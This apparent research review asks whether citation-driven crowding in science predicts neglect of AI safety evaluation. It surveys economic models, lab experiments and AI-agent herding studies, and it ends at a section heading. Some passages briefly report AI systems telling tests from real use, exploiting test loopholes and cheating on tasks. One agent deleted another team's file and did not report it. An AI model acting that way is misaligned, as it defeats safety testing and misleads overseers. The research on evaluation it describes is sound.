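# Crowding in science and in AI benchmarks: does it predict neglect of safety evaluation?

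## Citations, benchmarks and safety evaluations

Crowding in science means that more researchers work on a topic than its expected value to science or society would justify. The usual explanation is that papers on popular topics collect more citations, which help careers, so researchers drift towards topics where many others already work. Besides citations, research on artificial intelligence (AI) has benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and academics use to compare AI systems. Many of the best-known benchmarks measure ability, for example in mathematics or programming. If these attract researchers the way popular topics in science do, less effort may go into finding out whether AI systems cause harm. Whether crowding in science gives good reason to expect this in AI is an open question.

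The answer matters because companies and governments rely on safety tests when they decide how to handle a new system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, found that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. If the rewards of research steer people away from building better tests, universities, funders and conferences could change those rewards. That would do little if safety tests are scarce for some other reason, such as cost or lack of access to the models.

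### What citations do for a career

A citation is a reference in one publication to an earlier one. Authors cite to credit an idea, borrow a method or dispute a result, and databases count all of these alike. A paper's citation total is a rough measure of its influence. The best-known indicator for individual researchers is the h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Some evaluators prefer field-weighted scores, which divide a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, age and type, so that mathematicians are not penalized for working in a field with fewer citations than cell biology. Field weighting corrects for differences between disciplines but does less to correct for differences within one, where papers in a busy subfield can still gather citations faster than papers in a quiet one.

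Citations appear in written promotion rules less often than their reputation suggests. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, compared 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries. An estimated 92% use some quantitative measure of research output, but only about 27% mention citations. About 61% mention publication counts, and 79% mention success in winning funding.

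Citations may still count for more than the 27% implies, since committee members can look up an applicant's citation record whatever the written criteria say. *Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers* (2023) calls citation indicators the "currency of academic progression" in a number of countries. Their influence also depends on a researcher's age, because new papers need time to collect citations. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) points out that evaluators often judge early-career researchers by how many papers they have published. Young researchers may therefore care less about a topic's citations than about how quickly it yields something publishable.

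Citations are linked to funding through the applicant's track record. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) proposes strengthening this link by having funders first screen applicants for very highly cited papers and only then send proposals to expert reviewers, on the ground that this would pick out people with more later influence than review alone. This is not current practice. If citations partly reflect how busy a topic is, such a screen would also favor applicants who work on busy topics.

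*Metrics Over Merit* (2025) argues from incentives, without data, that a researcher under these pressures might avoid topics that take long to gain recognition, move to subfields where citations come fast, and drop promising projects that might not be cited. The main strategy is called citation herding, which means choosing a topic because many others work on it and will therefore cite the result. In *Academic Bubbles*, Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026) explain that herding is attractive because work on an active topic earns citations whether or not the topic turns out to matter, while the search for a new topic earns nothing until it succeeds.

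However, many people may work on a topic because it deserves the attention, so a busy topic is not necessarily a crowded one. Lowery and colleagues treat this as the main obstacle to measuring crowding, because important topics tend to be busy anyway. A study of crowding therefore needs a measure of importance that does not depend on how many people already work on a topic.

### How a benchmark works

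*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between tasks, datasets and benchmarks, which people often confuse. A task pairs a kind of input with the output it should produce, such as a recording of speech with its transcript. A dataset is a collection of such pairs. A task and dataset become a benchmark when researchers use them to compare systems, which requires a rule for scoring answers and a ranking of the systems by score.

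FrontierMath is a benchmark of this kind for mathematical ability. It has 338 problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, a model may reason at length and run code before it submits its answer as a short program. Each correct answer earns 1 point, and wrong or missing answers earn 0. The benchmark ranks models by the share of problems they solve, at least until saturation, when the best systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private. OpenAI, whose own models are tested on such benchmarks, helped to fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. The scores also depend on the quality of the problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI issued a new version to address errors in 42% of them.

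A safety benchmark can have the same parts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes a benchmark for reward hacking, which is when an AI agent cheats to complete a task. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files, with little supervision.) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, so lower is better. Among the 20 models listed, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6%.

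FrontierMath is a capability evaluation, a test of how well an AI system can perform tasks. Gray Swan's benchmark is a safety evaluation, a test of whether an AI system causes, permits or could cause harm. Some safety evaluations are not benchmarks. For example, Gray Swan also runs competitions in which members of the public try to get models to break their rules. Participants devise their attacks as they go, so there is no fixed set of tasks. These competitions have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024.

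Capability and safety evaluations also overlap. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to search the records of its capability tests for cheating. The monitor read each model's full sequence of reasoning and actions, so tests of ability also provided evidence of whether the models broke the rules. A test of whether a model could help make a weapon likewise measures ability for a safety purpose. The total number of safety evaluations therefore depends on how such cases are classified. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim, is also in doubt, since a benchmark with "safety" in its name may mostly measure general ability.

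### What would count as neglect

Neglect means too little effort relative to the importance of what there is to measure. A small share of all effort is not necessarily neglect, since plenty of subjects deserve a small share. Fast growth does not rule out neglect either, because the need for research may grow faster. Suppose, for illustration, that each hazard from AI calls for ten studies a year, and that the number of hazards rises from 5 to 40 as systems gain new abilities. The number of studies needed would then rise from 50 to 400 a year, and the number carried out could grow quickly but still fall short.

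| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI evaluation papers | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Safety evaluation papers | 10 | 200 |
| Safety share | 1% | 4% |
| Safety papers needed | 50 | 400 |
| Shortfall | 40 | 200 |

The number of safety papers has grown twentyfold and their share has quadrupled, yet the shortfall has grown fivefold. If there were 15 hazards in year 5 instead of 40, the field would need only 150 papers, and its 200 papers, still a 4% share, would be more than enough. But those papers could be unevenly spread across hazards. If 160 of them dealt with four popular hazards, the other eleven would have only 40 papers instead of the 110 they needed.

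Real counts can fill the first three rows of that table, but nobody can count the papers needed, so the shortfall can't be calculated. The search for neglect therefore has to rely on four signs, which may not all appear together: few papers, few citations, few results in developers' own reports, and important risks that nobody measures.

Papers are the easiest form of safety work to count. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, safety papers at three leading conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Their share of papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Only 55 papers over the whole period dealt mainly with evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Conference counts leave out company reports, preprints and blog posts, where much safety work appears.

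Citation counts can instead favor safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, found in *Still a drop in the bucket* that safety made up about 2% of AI research, but that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. These figures cover all safety research, not just evaluation. Still, a researcher who cared only about citations might see them as a reason to move into safety.

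Developers' reports are harder to interpret because a missing result may mean that the company never ran the test, or that it ran the test and kept the result private. Not running the test may be a sign of neglect, whereas withholding the result is secrecy, but outsiders see no result in either case.

Unmeasured risks are the most direct evidence about importance, because finding them means starting from a list of harms and checking which ones have tests. Bengio and colleagues report, for instance, that evidence is particularly sparse on failures that arise when AI systems interact with financial, educational or healthcare systems. But someone has to list and rank the harms, and the experts who contributed to that review disagree about how severe the risks may become.

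### The prediction in five links

The argument from crowding in science to neglect in AI has five links, and each can fail on its own.

1. Popular topics bring rewards. A paper on a busy topic should collect more citations than an equally good paper on an equally important but quiet one.
2. Researchers follow the reward. They have to know which topics pay and be free to move. People with secure jobs have less to gain, so they should herd less than people who still need a post.
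3. The crowd costs science lasting influence. Work on the busy topic should fade sooner than its early citations suggest, or take the place of work that would have lasted longer.
4. Benchmarks attract crowds in the same way. Attention should pile up on a few of them, which researchers can express with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (equal attention for all) towards 1 (one benchmark gets everything). It should also pile up because others use those benchmarks, and not because they are the best tests.
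5. Safety evaluation is on the losing side. The crowd should form around capability tests, and the people in it should be people who would otherwise have worked on safety evaluation.

The fourth link has another, harmless explanation. A benchmark is useful partly because many people use it, since researchers can compare two systems only if both have been tested on the same benchmark. Some concentration is therefore worth having, but it is hard to say how much. Paullada and colleagues concluded from their survey of the literature that the field had concentrated too much, and that a narrow focus on benchmarks "pushes out" other work. They mainly meant research that ties models more carefully to the setting in which people will use them, which is not the same as safety evaluation.

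The study of science offers little help with the fifth link, because a theory of crowding does not predict which topics will become popular. Safety benchmarks could themselves become crowded. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 economic theory of incentives gives a reason to expect otherwise. As *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) summarises it, rewards for measurable performance divert effort from contributions that are harder to measure. If this applies to safety, tests that yield a clean percentage, such as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, could still attract a fair amount of work. Harms that are hard to score, such as damage that builds up slowly across a hospital or a school system, would be neglected.

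If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. Safety evaluation could still be neglected if a link failed. For example, work on capability benchmarks might prove to have lasting value, contrary to the third link, while researchers still measured too few hazards. Neglect could also have causes other than crowding, since tests cost money, outsiders cannot always get access to the models, and some harms are hard to provoke in a laboratory. To attribute neglect to crowding, a study would have to show that effort went to something more popular instead of safety evaluation, and that the rewards were the reason.

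## Models of why researchers crowd into popular topics

Economists have built several models in which researchers crowd into a popular topic even though each researcher acts sensibly. These models show which conditions would be enough to produce crowding, but not whether any real field meets them.

A example with two topics shows the basic mechanism. Suppose that 80 researchers work on topic A and 20 on topic B, and that 5% of the researchers in a topic cite each paper on it. A paper then gets 4 citations in A and 1 in B. Suppose also that a paper on A has a social value of 1 and a paper on B has a social value of 2. If an author's reward is c per citation and v per unit of social value, a paper on A brings a reward of 4c + v and a paper on B brings c + 2v. The reward for B is larger only if v is greater than 3c, so a researcher will choose the more valuable topic only if employers and funders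 reward a unit of social value more than three times as much as a citation.

The required ratio rises as researchers move from B to A, because those who stay in B give up more citations. If ten researchers leave B for A, a paper earns 4.5 citations in A and 0.5 in B, so a unit of value must bring more than four times the reward of a citation to keep the other ten in B. If the researchers had started evenly divided, citations would have favored neither topic, and any reward for value would have made B the better choice. The citation incentive would do no harm if A were the more valuable topic, because it would then draw researchers there.

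### Popularity against quality

Olszewski (2018), in *A theory of citations*, adds differences in talent. Each researcher writes one paper, on topic X or topic Y, and knows how valuable it would be on each. The paper's expected citations equal its value multiplied by the share of later researchers who work on its topic. "Partisan" researchers choose the topic where their paper would be more valuable, while "strategic" researchers care only about citations. If 80% of later researchers work on X and 20% on Y, a strategic researcher would choose Y only if the paper would be more than four times as valuable there.

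In one of Olszewski's examples, two-thirds of researchers are better at topic X, one-third are better at topic Y, and half of each group is strategic. If everyone wrote on the topic they were better at, X would have two-thirds of the researchers. But with twice as many people on X, a strategic researcher will choose it unless their paper on Y would be more than twice as good. Each switch makes X more popular, so the remaining strategic researchers need a larger advantage on Y to stay. The switching stops when X has 75% of the researchers and strategic researchers stay on Y only if their papers there would be more than three times as good. By then, half of the strategic researchers who are better at Y have switched to X. They are a twelfth of all researchers and a quarter of those who are better at Y.

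Fewer researchers move to a popular topic when talent is specific to a topic. Someone who would write an excellent paper on Y and a poor one on X has little to gain from X's popularity. Olszewski connects this with mature fields, where it takes a long time to learn enough to write on a topic. However, each move may lose more research value, because the gap between the researcher's two possible papers is wider. Topic-specific talent can therefore raise or lower the total value of research.

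The harm also depends on how much the topics differ in popularity. If they are almost equally popular, researchers gain few extra citations by moving, and if hardly anyone is suited to Y, few researchers can leave it. In a version of the same example, the loss is greatest when slightly under a quarter of researchers are suited to Y. A very small topic may therefore be small mainly because few people are good at it.

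Olszewski considers two changes to how evaluators count citations. The first is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its topic, a finer version of field weighting. This would eliminate the advantage of popular topics, but Olszewski doubts that it is practical because many papers belong to more than one topic. The second is to give more weight to citations that arrive late. When the popularity of topics changes over time, an author can't be sure that a topic popular today will still attract citations later, so the paper's value matters more. But Olszewski suspects that a long wait for rewards would also weaken the incentive to do research at all.

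The model leaves out new topics and the way papers build on one another. It also assumes that citations would measure social value exactly if nobody chose topics strategically. Olszewski presents many of the results more as prompts for thought than as firm answers.

### Why researchers stay after bad news

In July 2026, Lowery and colleagues presented a model centered on new topics and how news about them spreads. At any moment, a researcher can search for a new topic, work on an active one or do neither. Universities and funders cannot see the effort that either kind of work takes, but they can see publications and citations, and they learn a topic's social value once it matures.

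In the model, a field has at most one active topic at a time. When it has none, researchers can search for one, and they find one sooner if more of them search. A public signal then marks the new topic as promising or speculative. Promising topics are more likely to be significant, but the signal can be wrong. Bad news may also turn a promising topic into a speculative one before it matures. A topic matures sooner if more researchers work on it. Once mature, a significant topic raises society's output, and an insignificant one lowers it because researchers have misdirected their effort.

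Lowery and colleagues assume that a speculative topic has at most an even chance of being significant, so society would do better if everyone dropped it. Researchers drop it if citations and prestige matter little to their careers. Once these rewards are strong enough, all of them keep working on the topic until it matures, which Lowery and colleagues call an academic bubble. A bubble can form without anyone being mistaken, because the topic's odds are public knowledge. A researcher who left would give up a steady flow of citations for an unrewarded search that is likely to take someone working alone a long time.

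The two-topic illustration shows the same pull. Suppose researchers learn that a paper on A has a social value of 0 instead of 1, with all else unchanged. Writing on B is now more rewarding only if a unit of social value brings more than 1.5 times the reward of a citation, so a researcher who gets the same reward for each would still write on A.

In this model, ending rewards for citations to reduce crowding could leave too little research. Researchers would then be rewarded only when a topic matures, which may take a long time, and the topic may turn out to be worthless. Risk-averse researchers need some compensation for accepting that risk. Researchers also benefit from their colleagues' work, so each is tempted to let the others do it. And because a topic matures slowly when few people work on it, someone who expects the others to stay away has less reason to start, and in the worst case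 nobody does any research.

Citations ease both problems. They insure researchers by rewarding work even on a topic that later fails, and they coordinate researchers by making it worthwhile to join a topic that others are studying. If universities could see effort, the best arrangement would have every researcher working, and only on promising topics. When effort is hidden and there are no career rewards, only some researchers take part, and possibly none. Career rewards can get everyone to take part, but when research takes a lot of effort, the best contract also rewards work on speculative topics, so society accepts bubbles in order to get the promising research done.

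This defense of citations depends on how much people need to be paid to do research. If most scientists would work hard on promising topics anyway, stronger career rewards would do little except create bubbles. The comparison also covers only contracts in which pay rises linearly with output and with a measure of status based on citations and prestige. Lowery and colleagues note that prizes, another option, may encourage exploration but concentrate the risk. Whichever contract is best, the model implies that people with secure jobs should herd less. Lowery and colleagues test this prediction on publications about human genes.

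### Too little exploration

Even after someone has found a new idea, work on it may earn few citations. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, divide the life of an idea into exploration, breakthrough and incremental advance. During exploration, a few scientists try the idea in different settings. They often find that it does not work and rarely publish those results, and the papers they do publish have a small audience. If the idea succeeds, a breakthrough brings high-profile papers and many new researchers. Researchers then work out the remaining details, and each further paper adds less.

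One of their cases is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for copying DNA. In 1967, biologists isolated a bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park. Nine years later, other scientists isolated the enzyme it uses to copy its DNA at high temperatures. Few people cited either finding at the time. In the 1980s, Kary Mullis devised PCR, for which he later won a Nobel Prize. The method requires repeated heating, which broke down ordinary enzymes, so scientists had to keep adding more. The enzyme from the hot spring bacterium withstood the heat, which let scientists automate the method and use it widely.

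Crowding sets in after the breakthrough, when the idea is mature and its fairly predictable results attract researchers. Because many people work on it, each paper can collect many citations, which attract still more people. Researchers can therefore have good reason to continue long after the value of another paper has fallen. This differs from an academic bubble, where the topic is likely to prove worthless, because here the topic was a success but most of the gains have already been made.

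Bhattacharya and Packalen draw their model as curves on a diagram, without equations for how researchers choose, so it can't be used to calculate how much exploration a field needs or how many people would move if the rewards changed. Their example, PCR, was a success, so it is weak evidence of the return on exploration as a whole. Bhattacharya and Packalen accept that most new ideas fail, but argue that scientists can't tell in advance which ones will, so failed exploration deserves rewards too. Like Lowery and colleagues, they would keep rewarding citations, and they propose adding a measure of novelty.

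New ideas can also fail because researchers wait for one another. *Fear of novelty* (2015) models scholars who adopt a new idea only if they expect a critical mass of their peers to do the same. Each scholar has only a rough private impression of how good the idea is. The model produces long periods in which new ideas fail, broken by sudden shifts.

Researchers can crowd into a field even when they aren't rewarded for citations. *Research Waves* (Baccara, Levy and Razin, 2024) models researchers who choose permanently between two fields and whose careers depend on how promising other people think their chosen field is. Suppose the only possible news about a field is bad, as when a drug trial reveals a serious side effect. Every month without such news makes the field look better. The first researchers enter whichever field looks better at the start. Their work tests that field, so the absence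 of bad news soon becomes stronger evidence in its favor, and more people follow. Unless bad news comes early enough, everyone ends up in that field and nobody explores the other.

If news instead comes as breakthroughs, a long period without one makes a field look less promising, and some researchers may switch to the other. Rewards for citations then make it less likely that researchers will explore both fields. In the bad-news case, these rewards only speed up a rush that would have happened anyway, and grants can change which field researchers rush into but can't split them between the two. So if Baccara and colleagues are right about how researchers form their expectations, giving citations less weight might not be enough to spread researchers across fields.

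### Rewards for what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show that a valuable task can also be neglected without a crowd, when one worker has two tasks. They give the example of a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for higher scores may make the teacher work harder, but it can also lead the teacher to spend less time on what the tests leave out.

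How large the bonus should be depends on how far the tasks compete for time. If an employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best bonus for each unit of effort on the measured task is:

B₁ − (B₂ × d)

B₁ is the value of one more unit of effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more unit on the unmeasured task, and d is the effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured task gains. If each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour away from creative thinking, and an hour of creative thinking is worth twice as much as an hour on basic skills, the best bonus is zero. If the tasks help each other, d is negative, and the bonus should be larger than the value of the measured task alone.

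In an extreme case, an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other, and the job is worthless unless the worker does some of the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a builder who can be judged on finishing on time but not on attention to detail. Any bonus for speed would lead the builder to ignore detail altogether, so a fixed wage is better. This assumes that people on a fixed wage will still do some work willingly and will divide their time as the employer asks. Many researchers probably fit that description, but few have tasks that are perfect substitutes, so they seem more likely to shift some of their effort to the measured task than all of it.

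An employer can also give the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best arrangement groups the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the harder-to-measure tasks into another with weaker incentives. The bonus in the first job then doesn't affect how the person in the second job divides their time.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* applies this theory to AI research in a model where reviewers also adapt. Authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to get accepted, while reviewers choose between careful checking and quick signals of quality. Work designed for acceptance takes less effort to produce, so it can increase the number of submissions and leave reviewers less time for each. If reviewers then rely more on quick signals, such work gains a further advantage. If each group's best choice depends on what enough of the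 other group is doing, two states can be stable: exploratory work with careful review, and work designed for acceptance with review based on quick signals. A small reform may then fail, while a large one could have a lasting effect even if it is temporary. The paper uses illustrative numbers, so it does not establish which state AI research is in.

### What AI evaluation would have to be like

None of these models applies automatically to AI evaluation. Olszewski's would apply only if researchers benefit more from a type of evaluation when many others work on it, and can move between capability and safety evaluation without a large loss of quality. Universities and funders would also have to judge both kinds of work by the same count. If they compared safety papers only with other safety papers, the number of researchers working on capability benchmarks would not matter. Safety evaluation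 would also have to be the less popular of the two, since researchers in the model move towards the larger topic.

An academic bubble could form around a benchmark only if researchers knew that further work on it was probably of little value, perhaps because the benchmark was saturated or its questions contained errors. They would still have to get citations for that work, and get none while they looked for a better test. They would also have to be free to choose their work, so the model would not describe employees whose company tells them which tests to run.

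Bhattacharya and Packalen's account would apply if early work on new kinds of safety tests earned little credit but later tests depended on it. It would fit badly if the people who created a test received citations from everyone who used it, because successful exploration would then be well rewarded. The bandwagon that Baccara and colleagues describe would arise only if evaluators specialized in ways that are hard to reverse and grew more confident in a line of research simply because nobody had found anything wrong with it.

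Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory requires that safety be harder to measure than capability, that rewards follow the measurements, and that time spent on one reduce the time left for the other. It does not require one topic to be more popular than another. If the same people did both kinds of work, a reward for high capability scores could draw them away from safety evaluation. The reward could instead encourage safety evaluation if the two shared so much software and data that progress on one made the other easier. If separate teams did the work, rewards for capability scores would not change how the safety team spent its time, but they could still affect how many people and computers it received.

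## Experiments on crowding

Models of crowding make assumptions about how researchers respond to information and rewards. Experiments can test these assumptions by changing what people see and recording what they choose. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) did this with a game about searching for gems. The title refers to the story of a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

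### Rubies and diamonds

Five players face five mountains, each hiding a gem. Each gem has a 60% chance of being a topaz and a 20% chance each of being a ruby or a diamond. The values vary between rounds, and in one version they are 1, 6 and 11. The players choose a mountain one after another, seeing where earlier players went but not what they found. Once all five have chosen, everyone learns which gems were in the chosen mountains, and the players choose again from the same five mountains. They earn the value of both their gems. Players who pick the same mountain all receive its full value, much as several researchers can build on the same finding.

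In some rounds, the experimenters show everyone one of the gems before the first choice. Suppose it is a ruby. A player who tries an unknown mountain instead finds a gem worth 4 on average, 2 less than the ruby, but has a 20% chance of finding a diamond, which would be worth 5 more than the ruby in the second period. That chance is worth only 1 to the player, so a self-interested player takes the ruby. But all five players could move to the diamond in the second period, so the chance is worth 5 to the group.

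If everyone takes the ruby twice, each player earns 12. If the experimenters had shown nothing, the players would have spread out over all five mountains and earned an average of about 13 each. Free and accurate information about a good option can therefore leave every player worse off.

Hoelzemann and colleagues recruited 180 people, mainly students, through a laboratory in Vienna. The main version of the game ran for 480 rounds, with these results:

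| Gem shown at the start | Unknown mountains explored | Diamond found, if there was one | Group earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| Topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| Ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| Diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and rounds, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate that showing a ruby cut group earnings by about 5%. Groups that saw a ruby earned €4.84 more in the first period but €7.97 less in the second, a net loss of about 63 cents per player. Showing a topaz made no significant difference, because players avoided it.

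Some players explored even after seeing a ruby, although the theory predicts that self-interested players would not. Attitudes to risk explain some of this. The least risk-averse quarter of players were 17 percentage points more likely than the others to pass up the ruby in the first period.

Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain earned anything from it, showing a ruby reduced exploration by 20 percentage points, compared with 39 in the main version. Showing a ruby had no effect when only the first player earned anything. Academic research is probably closer to the main version, because latecomers still get much of the credit. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate by Hill and Stein that the second paper to report a finding receives about 79% as many citations as the first.

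The game does not include citation herding, because a mountain is never worth more when other players choose it. People crowded onto the ruby merely because they knew its value. If a popular topic also brought extra citations, crowding would presumably be worse.

A ready-made benchmark could act like the ruby. Researchers who use one can expect a score that reviewers understand and can compare with other scores. To test for a harm that has no benchmark, researchers must first build a test, which may not measure anything useful. If it works, others can use it too, so much of the benefit goes to people who took no risk.

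This comparison has limits. A benchmark that is the best available option resembles the diamond, but its creators may earn citations from its users, whereas players in the game get no bonus for finding a diamond. The streetlight effect could also occur within safety evaluation, where an established test of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests could keep researchers from looking for hazards that nobody has tested for.

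### Reviewers and novel proposals

Researchers usually need funding to explore new ideas. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied how reviewers treat novel ideas in a real grant competition at a US medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. The top 12 won $2,500 each and a better chance at $1 million in later grants. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 faculty members, who gave 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

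To measure novelty, a librarian labeled each proposal with keywords from a standard medical vocabulary. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 33 were new, its novelty would be 50%.

The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel ones (standard error 0.64), a gap about equal to the standard deviation of all the scores. The estimate comes from 689 scores of proposals by applicants within the university, whose publication records were available. Scores dropped mainly among the most novel fifth, while moderately novel proposals scored higher than those with little novelty.

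Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, so novel proposals did not systematically go to harsher reviewers, but they may still have differed in quality from other proposals. The researchers adjusted for each proposal's topic and length and for the applicant's publication record, but they could not rule out that highly novel research is less likely to succeed. Their result on expertise is more clearly causal. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away.

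Other evidence suggests that reviewers prefer novelty. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* cites a study by Machado (2026) of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as more novel, while the AI model GPT-4o was not. This preference among human reviewers may be compatible with the medical school result, because an unusual combination of keywords is not the same as an idea that people see as new, and because moderate novelty also helped at the medical school.

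If reviewers do penalize very novel proposals, researchers have a reason to stay with familiar topics. This could hold back both tests for new hazards and new kinds of capability tests. It would contribute to the neglect of safety evaluation in particular only if proposals for safety tests were highly novel more often than proposals for capability tests.

### AI agents choosing what to read

AI agents do a growing share of AI research, including generating ideas, running experiments and writing papers, so their choices could add to crowding or relieve it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, gave 1,000 agents the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent was a fresh run of the model GPT-5.6 Sol and chose which papers it would read in full, picking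 any number, including none.

The agents belonged to ten communities of 100 and chose papers one after another. In five communities, each agent saw how many earlier agents had selected each paper. In the other five, the control condition, agents saw no counts. Agents that saw the counts chose 14.3 papers on average, compared with 17.3 in the control condition. Together they selected 73 different papers, compared with 90.

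Attention was also less equal in the communities with counts, where the Gini coefficient averaged 0.844, versus 0.753 in the control condition. The gap remained when Chupilkin compared equal numbers of selections from each community, so it did not arise just because agents with counts chose fewer papers. But most of the inequality appeared even without popularity counts, because runs of the same model have similar preferences. One paper was chosen by every agent in both conditions. A high Gini coefficient for benchmarks could likewise reflect shared preferences.

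A second experiment tested the effect of popularity separately from the agents' own taste. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling appeal and set up pairs of ten-agent communities. In the first community of each pair, ten papers started with five fictitious selections and the other ten started with none. In the second, the starting counts were reversed. Agents selected a paper 60% of the time when it had a head start and 14% when it did not. Since the papers were the same, the difference of 46 percentage points must come from the displayed counts. Part of it may come from agents avoiding papers that showed zero selections when others showed five.

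This is strong evidence that popularity can cause an AI agent to select a paper. However, the agents only drew up reading lists, with no penalty for longer ones, and did not read the papers or use them in research. All the agents were runs of a single model with reasoning set to low.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 large language models with people. It adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some participants could see how often others had downloaded each one. The AI agents read song lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. When songs appeared in order of popularity, the models' recommendations moved about four times as far from their independent choices as people's downloads had. More capable models generally herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human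 level.

People also corrected their mistakes more reliably than the AI agents did. In 15 of 16 human groups, the popularity of songs matched independent taste better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. When the AI agents saw songs in order of popularity, the average change was close to zero. The comparison is rough, because people listened to songs while the models read lyrics, and Hashemi and colleagues call for a matched human experiment. A choice of song is also much easier to reverse than a choice of research topic.

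### AI agents proposing research

Agents might follow popularity when they choose what to read but not when they choose what to study. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had agents write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of AI, using only literature published by the end of 2025. In one condition, the agents saw a list of the most common tasks and methods in recent papers, with the share of papers on each. They could have used this list to avoid crowded topics.

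The list did little to make the proposals more varied. Zhong and colleagues scored variety by how much of each proposal's content did not appear in similar proposals. For two of the six models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, variety stayed about the same or fell in all four areas when the list was added. In research on machine learning systems, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% without the list and 15% with it, while papers by human researchers scored 85%.

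Assigning each agent its own topic worked much better. Agents running the same model then scored 14% instead of 3% for the variety of papers they cited. The score stayed at 14% when they could also see one another's proposals. Crowding may therefore depend more on how topics are assigned than on what information the agents see. A company could direct some of its agents to safety evaluation, whatever topics they would have chosen themselves.

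More variety would not necessarily mean better research. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, they gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas did not appear in any human paper from 2026. Most of these ideas seem to have been weak rather than neglected opportunities.

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas from 12 scientific fields with papers by human researchers. Each agent started with five related papers, and most could search for more. Within a research area, the average difference between two AI ideas was 7.5% smaller than between two human papers, even though every system had instructions to propose something novel. The strongest of the five models, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas. The other four were small open-weight models.

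Only 10.5% of the ideas posed a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. If agents behave the same way in AI evaluation, they may be better at improving existing tests than at identifying hazards that no test covers. However, Tang and Yang did not vary the popularity of topics, so their results do not show that the agents were following a crowd. Starting every agent from a handful of related papers may itself have made the ideas similar.

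### The choice between safety and capability

These experiments show that information about a good option can reduce exploration, and that showing AI agents how popular an option is can change what they select. None of them tested how people or AI agents choose between safety and capability evaluation.

The experiments also leave out most of what shapes a research career. Players of the gem game earned an average of €15.40 for about an hour and had no jobs or reputations at stake. The grant competition involved real money, but Boudreau and colleagues measured how reviewers scored proposals, not whether applicants switched to safer topics afterwards. No experiment included a company that decides which tests its employees run or how much computing power they get.

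A more direct test would be to offer researchers funding for either a safety project or a capability project and randomly vary the citation counts they see for earlier work on each. If higher counts for capability work drew people away from safety projects of equal merit, citation herding would partly explain the neglect. Varying grant size or access to models would show how much those matter by comparison. The test would be easy to run with AI agents, because Chupilkin's method would need only a different set of abstracts.

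## Publication records across the sciences

Publication records cover millions of papers and whole careers, so they can show whether crowding occurs among working scientists as well as among players in a laboratory game. But scientists are not assigned to topics at random, so papers on a busy topic may get more citations because the topic is important or attracts better researchers. The most useful studies separate these explanations from the effect of the crowd.

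### Popular and neglected genes

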